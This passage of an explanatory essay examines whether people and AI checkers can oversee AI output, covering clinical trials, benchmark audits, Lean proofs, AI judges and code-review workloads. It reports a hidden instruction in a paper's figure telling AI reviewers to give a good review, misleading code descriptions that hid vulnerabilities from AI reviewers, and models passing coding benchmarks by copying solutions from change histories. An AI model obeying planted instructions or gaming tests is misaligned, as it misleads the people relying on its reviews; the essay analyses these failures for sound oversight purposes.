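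The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people alone had outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI had outperformed people, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
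|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the AI's prediction counts as the output under review, the formula implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors in the bird task and changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones in the hotel task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which seems likely but is only a hypothesis.

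The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but showed an average gain on creating content (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain itself rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. One explanation is that a writer can supply the idea and let the AI fill in the routine parts, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. The gain therefore gives little support to reviewing finished drafts, because an employee who approves a complete reply isn't sharing the writing.

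The "better of the two" is a demanding standard because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better, and choosing the winner after seeing the results partly rewards luck. The 2024 analysis also includes few experiments with generative AI, so its findings mostly concern earlier kinds of AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the experiments. Their October 2026 release covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second comparison uses only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight outliers shrinks the loss to −0.20. The agents may also have misread some papers, and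 the researchers' final checks covered just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the results agree with those of the first analysis, which used almost entirely different experiments.

Medicine has plenty of research on language models, but little of it compares a person and an AI together with the AI alone. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 for studies that compared people working with and without a model, and found ten that qualified. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, the combination did not always do better.

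### Doctors with a chatbot

In the best-known of these comparisons, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The study took place in late 2023. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

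The doctors' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and Goh and colleagues estimated that it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

Some of the doctors probably never saw the excellent advice the AI could give. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for the model alone, while the doctors had to decide for themselves what to ask. More than half of those with the chatbot had previously used such tools less than once a month or not at all. A doctor who asks too narrow a question can miss good advice without ever overruling the AI.

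In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this with the same cases and scoring method but a different workflow. A facilitator showed 70 doctors how to paste each whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. The system gave its own assessment and could also compare it with the doctor's, pointing out where the two disagreed and criticising both. Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first averaged 85%. Those who answered first and then consulted it went from 75% to 82%.

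So a better workflow recovered most of what the doctors in the earlier trial had missed, although the doctors using it also had more experience with chatbots. They did not beat the AI, which averaged 87% in one analysis and 90% in the preprint's summary, and neither group differed significantly from it. When doctors consulted the AI second, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

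Other researchers have varied how the AI presents its diagnosis to the doctor. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, while a diagnosis alone or a ranked list of five diagnoses made no significant difference.

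This may not show that explanations help people catch errors, which would contradict much of the earlier research. Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, much the same as those who saw only the diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it produced its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%). In the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer gave a significant advantage. The ranked list seems to have been a bad idea, since radiologists followed its first choice at least 63% of the time when it was wrong.

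In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, a newer model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Less experienced doctors improved significantly, but specialists did not. When none of the model's ten suggestions was correct, doctors often failed to improve or got worse. AI seems to help most the people it outperforms, and they are poorly placed to correct its mistakes.

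Training may matter as well as workflow, although doctors in Qazi's trial were still susceptible to bad advice after a 20-hour course. All these trials used models that OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024 and has since replaced with stronger ones. Unless doctors have become better at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones, they will now find it harder to improve on the AI.

### What written cases leave out

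In these trials, the "AI alone" depended on a lot of human work. Someone had already examined the patient, chosen the tests and decided which facts to include in the write-up. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases assumed all of this had been done. Spitzer's case descriptions averaged 55 words and came with at least one scan. Goh and colleagues left out very simple and extremely rare cases. A score of 92% on such a test measures how well a model interprets a case that a person has already prepared. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would manage a worried patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

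*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came somewhat closer to real practice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o from 40 difficult cases. The patients answered only what the doctors asked. In about half of the consultations, a separate AI assistant listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses and further questions to ask.

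After statistical adjustment, doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. Assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. The AI alone also still depended on doctors, because it received only the answers to questions that a doctor chose to ask.

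The assistant would probably help doctors less in ordinary practice than it did in the trial, because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up and the cases were unusually hard. On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 percentage points worse with the assistant. This drop may be partly an artefact, because the researchers defined "easy" by how well the unassisted doctors had done, and some of those doctors may have been lucky. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

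The simulation still left out much of a real consultation. Doctors could request the results of a physical examination but could not perform one, and there were no return visits after a failed treatment.

### Where a person adds accuracy

People can improve on an AI when they know something it doesn't. For example, a student might ask her university about late fees and get an AI-written reply that is reasonable given her message alone. An employee who calls her and learns that she is sleeping in her car can correct that reply without being smarter than the AI. This advantage may shrink if the university connects the AI to more of its records, but the records won't include what the student hasn't told anyone.

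People can also help when their mistakes differ from the AI's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a person working alone is wrong in 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 2% of cases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 98% of the time. If the person makes all of the AI's mistakes plus some of her own, no method of choosing between their answers can be right more than 90% of the time.

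Unrelated errors are not enough, though, because the person also has to know when to give way to the AI. In this example, the AI is right and the person wrong in 18% of cases, and the reverse is true in only 8%. If she insists on her own answer whenever they disagree, accuracy falls to 80%, the same as without the AI.

The simulated consultations suggest that doctors and AI share many errors. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 57% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and in 40% of those where it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, so much of what looks like deference to the AI may be mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

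A poor workflow can also create shared errors. Everett's team instructed their system to analyse each case independently, even when the same message included the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases where the AI saw those answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it worked without them. Such agreement partly repeats the doctor's own opinion, so it isn't independent confirmation. The simplest remedy is to get the AI's assessment before giving it the doctor's.

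Finally, people can improve accuracy if they see only the cases the AI is unsure about. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposed this in a keynote that *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises. His team had asked 227 radiologists to interpret chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not make them more accurate on average, because they gave its advice too little weight. It helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but its uncertain advice did harm. Rajpurkar would let the AI read the cases it is confident about and have clinicians read the rest, showing them its opinion only when they are unsure.

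Such a division can work much better than having a person review everything. In the example at the start of this section, reviewing all 1,000 replies lowered accuracy to 88.6%. Suppose instead that the system marks 200 replies as uncertain, and these include 80 of the 100 errors. If the same reviewer reads only those 200, they fix 32 wrong replies and introduce errors into about 7 correct ones. Accuracy rises to about 92.5%, and the reviewer reads a fifth as many replies.

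The result depends on whether the system assigns low confidence to the replies that are wrong. If it marked 200 replies for review at random, they would contain about 20 errors, and the reviewer would fix 8 of those and spoil about 11 correct replies. Even with good marking, 20 errors remain among the 800 replies that nobody reads, because the system assigned high confidence to those wrong replies.

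The evidence for dividing the work is encouraging but limited. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show a clear gain. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but the division may not be the cause, because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

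### When the AI checks the person

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, has reversed the usual arrangement by having an AI check people's work. Its clinical officers examine patients and make decisions, and a tool called AI Consult, running on GPT-4o, reads their notes and warns them of possible mistakes. The officer decides what to do about each warning. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda had previously used reminders built from fixed decision trees, but these could not cope with the variety of cases its staff saw.

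The formula still applies, with p now standing for the clinician's error rate. If clinicians make more mistakes than a good AI system would, the AI has more errors to catch and fewer correct decisions to spoil. A false warning does little damage unless the clinician acts on it, though frequent false warnings would waste her time and lead her to ignore the tool. Software can also read the two-hundredth note as thoroughly as the first.

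Michigan Public (2026) describes how this worked for a clinical officer named Njeri. While examining an infant, she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She credited the AI tool with helping her and said that on any other day she would have missed the sound and "that child would have just gone home". The AI could not have found the defect alone, because it could not listen to the child's heart.

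In 2025, OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the research, reported results from 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers. The trial's main measure was whether treatment failed within 14 days.

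According to epocrates, a medical reference service, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI and 2.0% in the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But reviewers who did not know which officers had used the tool rated its users' notes as more complete, their diagnoses as more appropriate and their treatment choices as sounder. Experts also examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and considered more than 90% safe and appropriate.

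Better decisions may not have changed what happened to most patients, many of whom would have recovered anyway. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. To have a good chance of detecting a 16% reduction in treatment failures, from 2.0% to about 1.7%, it would have needed roughly 28,000 patients in each group. The trial therefore can't settle whether the tool improves patients' health, and it gives a reason for caution about every experiment that only scores diagnoses.

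Neither Penda study tested an AI working alone, so they can't show that a person and an AI together beat the AI. They do suggest that where a person has to see the patient anyway, an AI could check that person's work. But the person still does the whole job first, so the organisation gives up most of the labour savings expected from generative AI. A university might accept that for hardship claims, where an employee could write the decision and have the AI look for a missed rule or deadline, but probably not for questions about opening hours.

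## Whether AI can check AI output

An organisation has to automate the checking of the AI's output to keep the labour savings that Penda's arrangement gives up. It can do this with a fixed test, a formal proof or an AI judge. A fixed test compares an output with something already known. A formal proof lets a program confirm that a conclusion follows from stated premises. An AI judge is a second model that evaluates the output.

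### Fixed tests

At the support desk, a fixed test could protect students from invented visa deadlines. A program would find the date in each drafted reply, look up the official date, and hold the reply back if the two differed. It would check the ten-thousandth reply as thoroughly as the first. But it would pass a reply that gave the correct deadline for the wrong type of visa.

A program can check citations in a similar way, by searching for each cited work and flagging any it can't find. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references, using AI to tell fabrications from harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Most of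 these papers had presumably gone through peer review, so the audit found errors human reviewers had missed.

Checking that a cited work exists does not show whether it supports the claim. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports a complaint that current models cite real results but overstate them. To catch that, a person or an AI system has to read the cited paper.

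### When the tests are wrong

Programmers test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Two audits by OpenAI show that such tests can often be faulty, even in collections that people prepared carefully.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies tests the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

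The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, which are more likely to be faulty. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 were faulty. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a model could solve the problem correctly and still fail because it used another name.

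OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers looked at each task.

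| | AI agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4% of the set) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose main fault was a test that was too weak | 4.1% of the set | 9.4% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set. The audit found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, but that range doesn't include tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

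Weak tests are a more serious problem for human oversight than overly strict ones because they let incomplete fixes through silently. When an overly strict test rejects good code, somebody will probably notice the failure and investigate. The agents and the engineers also differed most on weak tests, with the engineers finding more than twice as many cases.

Models can also pass a test without solving the task. The best models passed 80.3% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied the solutions from the projects' change histories.

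### What a proof checker can settle

A formal proof avoids the problem of choosing examples, because it covers every case its statement describes. Someone writes the claim in a precise language such as Lean. A person or an AI then writes a proof in the same language, and Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the premises and the earlier steps. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive it looks.

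OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model had produced them while attempting about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a proof written in Lean, which software can check (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

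The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Lean would not have accepted an argument that depended on the wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the proofs that nobody has yet checked in Lean.

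Without a machine-checked proof, an expert has to read the argument, which is slow because AI output can contain a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one that had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would at least have spared experts from starting with the doubtful ones.

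Even when the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement matches what was intended. Suppose a university wants proof that its booking software never gives two students the same appointment. If the formal statement rules out only duplicate appointment numbers, the proof can be correct and the software can still book two students for the same ten o'clock slot. Lean can't detect this error because it has no access to what the university meant.

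Mathematicians face the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 open problems stated in Lean. Fifty of the statements came from an existing Google project, and Epoch had AI write the other 18. Epoch's staff reviewed those 18 but say that they are not Lean experts and that errors may exist. An AI that writes both the statement and the proof may also prove something easier than the original claim. In *Updates* (2026), gasstationmanager, a programmer who publishes AI-written Lean proofs, recommends keeping the statements in a separate folder and using software to confirm that each proof matches its statement. A person then has to read only the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

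Lean also can't check whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results earlier in 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

Formal proof could be used for much of the checking in mathematics and in some software. It is much less useful for a support desk, because nobody can formally specify what makes a reply considerate or everything a worried student needs to know.

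### AI judges and shared mistakes

An AI judge can check work that has no fixed answer. The desk's software would send it the student's message, the drafted reply and a list of criteria, such as whether the reply answers the question and includes everything important. The judge would return a verdict with reasons, and the software would then send the reply, ask for a new draft or pass the case to an employee.

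An AI judge may miss errors because it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 5% of its replies wrong. A judge that tends to make different mistakes misses 20% of those errors, while a judge that makes many of the same mistakes misses 60%.

| In 1,000 replies | Judge with different blind spots | Judge with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before checking | 50 | 50 |
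| Errors missed | 10 | 30 |
| Error rate after checking | 1% | 3% |

Adding judges helps only if they miss different errors. A second judge that independently missed 20% of errors would cut the 1% to 0.2%. A second copy of the judge with shared blind spots would leave the rate at about 3%, and its approval might make people more confident in the output.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas picking a wrong option at random would have produced a match a third of the time. In another dataset, of 349 models, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared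 more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

A judge that works out its own answer and compares it with the generator's misses an error only when it makes the identical mistake, so it can miss fewer than 60% of errors. For example, if it is wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong, it approves 60% of that half, or 30% of the errors. Kim and colleagues also found that such a judge underrates models that are better than itself, since it marks a correct answer as wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. A university that used last year's model to check this year's would therefore block some good replies.

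*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

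### Judges that favour similar models

Using a different model as the judge seems an obvious way to stop a model from favouring its own work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether that is enough. They needed a measure of similarity that allowed for accuracy, because two good models will often agree simply by both being right. Their measure is

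(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 90.5%, they score about 0.5. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models would.

Nine AI judges marked written answers from a range of models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct but only 67% of a large Meta Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41%.

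Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. This counts against the view that human oversight is temporary. Better models make fewer mistakes, but an AI judge may miss a larger share of those that remain. The number that get through can still fall, as in the earlier arithmetic of human review. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, mainly on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often today's judges miss an error in a letter or a program.

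### A judge can be misled

AI models can show something like automation bias too. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested models that reviewed code for security flaws, using 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. The models received notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes were true, some falsely described a missing safety check as present, and some falsely described an existing check as missing.

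False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and often raised it because the model looked for the check and found it. An organisation that combines several automatic checks should therefore be careful about telling an AI judge that an output has already passed a test, especially a weak one like some in SWE-Bench Pro.

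People can also mislead an AI judge on purpose. Liu and Gao cite an attack in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers. Retraction Watch reports that Nick Brown, who investigates suspect research, found an instruction hidden in a figure in a scientific paper, in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. It instructed any AI reviewer to give the paper "a balanced but ultimately good review". A human reviewer would not have obeyed it, though one who pasted the paper into a chatbot might have passed on the chatbot's favourable opinion.

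### Making the check more independent

An AI judge can become more useful even if the underlying model does not improve. Liu and Gao found that telling models to treat the notes with suspicion did not reliably help. They then added a separate step in which a model checked each note against the code, and they showed the reviewer which notes had failed. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes gave false assurances. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

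Giving the checker a different task can also help. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested models on short radiology scenarios that contained a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the other finding in only 8% of cases, although it nearly always did when asked to report everything significant. A separate AI critic with open-ended instructions restored every omitted finding in a test of 24 scenarios. The support desk could use such a critic to notice when a student asking about late fees has also said she is sleeping in her car. Twenty-four constructed scenarios are too few to show how often the critic would miss such a message in practice.

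Models from different companies can make the same mistake and still correct it when prompted. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google data in which two things were correlated but neither clearly caused the other. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models warned that the evidence was insufficient in at least 91.7% of cases. When it asked for practical advice, they did so in at most 18.3%. A request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the warning in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But that request told the models where to look, and an AI checker would need such a hint before anyone knew what was wrong.

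AI code review has had some success in practice too. Liu and Gao describe industrial systems in which an AI filters out most of a code analyser's false alarms while keeping most of the real ones. This saves programmers a lot of reading, but similar systems have sometimes discarded real vulnerabilities.

### Whether a judge has to be perfect

People who hold the temporary view can make the strong reply that human reviewers share blind spots too, and that an automatic checker only has to do better than they do. In the experiment with Python programmers, people resolved 39% of silent errors, so even the worse judge in the invented example, which catches 40%, would roughly match them if the errors were comparable. Experts can also miss the same faults. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed every task, but at least 82 faulty tasks remained.

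An organisation comparing an AI judge with its staff should test both on the same errors, give serious errors more weight, and count the good outputs that each would spoil. It should also look at which errors each finds. If the judge misses 30 errors in 1,000 replies and an employee would catch 12 of those, her work may be worth paying for even if she catches fewer errors overall, but it probably isn't if she would catch only one of the 30.

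AI mistakes can also spread further than human ones. An employee who misunderstands a visa rule can mislead students at one university, while a popular model that makes the same mistake could generate and approve the wrong advice at hundreds. Errors shared this widely are a good reason to take seriously Catalini, Hui and Wu's warning about relying on AI to verify AI.

### The work left for people

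A person still has to decide what an automatic check should test. For the support desk, that means listing the facts a reply must get right, deciding which errors matter most, and confirming that the test measures what the university wants. This takes skill, as the coding audits show, but a good test can then check any number of replies.

People also need to sample the outputs that the checks approve. In the earlier example, about 1% of the replies approved by one judge are wrong, compared with about 3% for the other, but the desk can't tell this from the verdicts. If employees properly verify 500 randomly chosen approved replies from each judge, they should find about 5 errors with the first and about 15 with the second.

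When a check finds an error, someone has to act on it. The audit of biomedical papers identified 2,810 with fabricated references. Only 1.6% of those papers had since been corrected or retracted, and none of those corrections or retractions addressed the fake references, according to R&D World.

Disagreement between models is a useful sign that a person should review a case, and the results on Colombian law suggest that one of the models will often be right. Disagreement can't reveal errors that all the models share, so the desk would still need its random samples. Some disputes also have no correct answer for a better model to find. If two models disagree about whether a loan from a student's parents counts as income, and the hardship rules don't mention such loans, the employee who takes the case has to decide what the rule will be.

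## Whether reviewers can keep pace and keep their skills

Writing tests, sampling approved replies and settling disputed cases all require time from people who know the work. Generative AI could produce more than these people have time to read. It could also leave fewer people who know the work, because people mostly learn a job by doing the routine tasks that AI now does.

### A company that doubled its output

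In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

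The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. More developers were also contributing, so the total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which left each with about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

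The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the number of pull requests also grew, the table converts these shares into rough numbers for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
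|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than before, commenting on about two-thirds more pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment. Silent approval isn't proof of carelessness, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add to a sound change, but here it looks as if reviewers had run out of time.

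The effect on quality is unclear. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also a favourable place to try AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects, so other companies may gain less.

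Many AI-assisted changes to public software projects also have no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular projects, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a review or comment.

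Evidence from other kinds of office work is mostly anecdotal. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, draws on a panel discussion with people from industry. The author of a report used to do about 80% of the work, and an expert reviewer did the rest. Now someone who knows little about the subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the reviewer does more than 80% of the work. Some reviewers can't keep up and "let it go".

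The shares could reverse even if no report took longer to review. Suppose an author used to spend eight hours on a report and a reviewer spent two. If the author now needs only half an hour, the reviewer's share of the total time rises from 20% to 80%, though she still spends two hours on each report. Her workload grows because the author can now send her 16 reports in an eight-hour day instead of one.

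### Approving without reading

Anthropic's Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even attentive users would probably approve most of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They seem more willing to push back on one large decision than on many small ones, though some may have changed their minds about what they wanted.

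About 62% of users have bypassed Claude's permission requests or told it to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. New users let Claude act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions, according to Anthropic figures in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

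Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring and stepping in when needed (on the loop), which could be a sensible use of their attention. This works only if they notice a bad command in time, and the approval figures can't show whether they do.

Anthropic tested this more directly by paying 1,053 people to do a coding exercise. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed. Asking a person to approve whatever the check let through would therefore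 have stopped very few additional dangerous commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making the automatic check the default on several plans in August 2026. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check or the testers blocked safe ones. But the low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were the same throughout the session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

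### Why unchecked work can pay

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer an explanation for why organisations might knowingly let unchecked work through. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on how fast people can think, what they have experienced, and how long consequences take to appear. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

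Catalini and colleagues argue that generative AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can judge them in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks fall into what they call the "runaway risk zone", where automation costs little and verification costs too much. They predict that organisations will automate these tasks anyway, because unverified use pays the organisation even when the harm to everyone else is greater than the gain.

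The arithmetic of review shows how this can happen. Review is worth its cost to everyone taken together when p × d × L > c + h. An organisation that bears only a share, s, of the loss from an error gains from review only when

s × p × d × L > c + h

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the support desk's replies are wrong, a reviewer catches half of the errors, an average error costs £300, and a check costs £1. If the reviewer never spoils a good reply, each check prevents an average of £3 of harm, so review is worthwhile. But if students bear three-quarters of that harm, each check saves the university only 75p, and the university would save money by sending the replies unread.

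Catalini and colleagues derive their predictions from assumptions, not from observing firms. Their result depends on the assumption that verification stays limited by human time. If something cheaper can do the checking, the gap need not widen. They reject using AI to check AI because models share blind spots, but even a weak check can be worth running if it costs almost nothing. Their advice to companies, including better monitoring tools and more reliable data to check outputs against, also depends on being able to lower the cost of verification.

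The falling cost of automation is a safer assumption, although the bills can be larger than expected. At the software company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is still about $19 per pull request, much less than an engineer's time would cost.

The claim about private gain also requires that organisations escape part of the harm they cause. If they had to bear all of it, s would rise to 1. The university in the example would then check its replies, but a firm whose outputs take days to verify would have to leave them unchecked or stop producing them.

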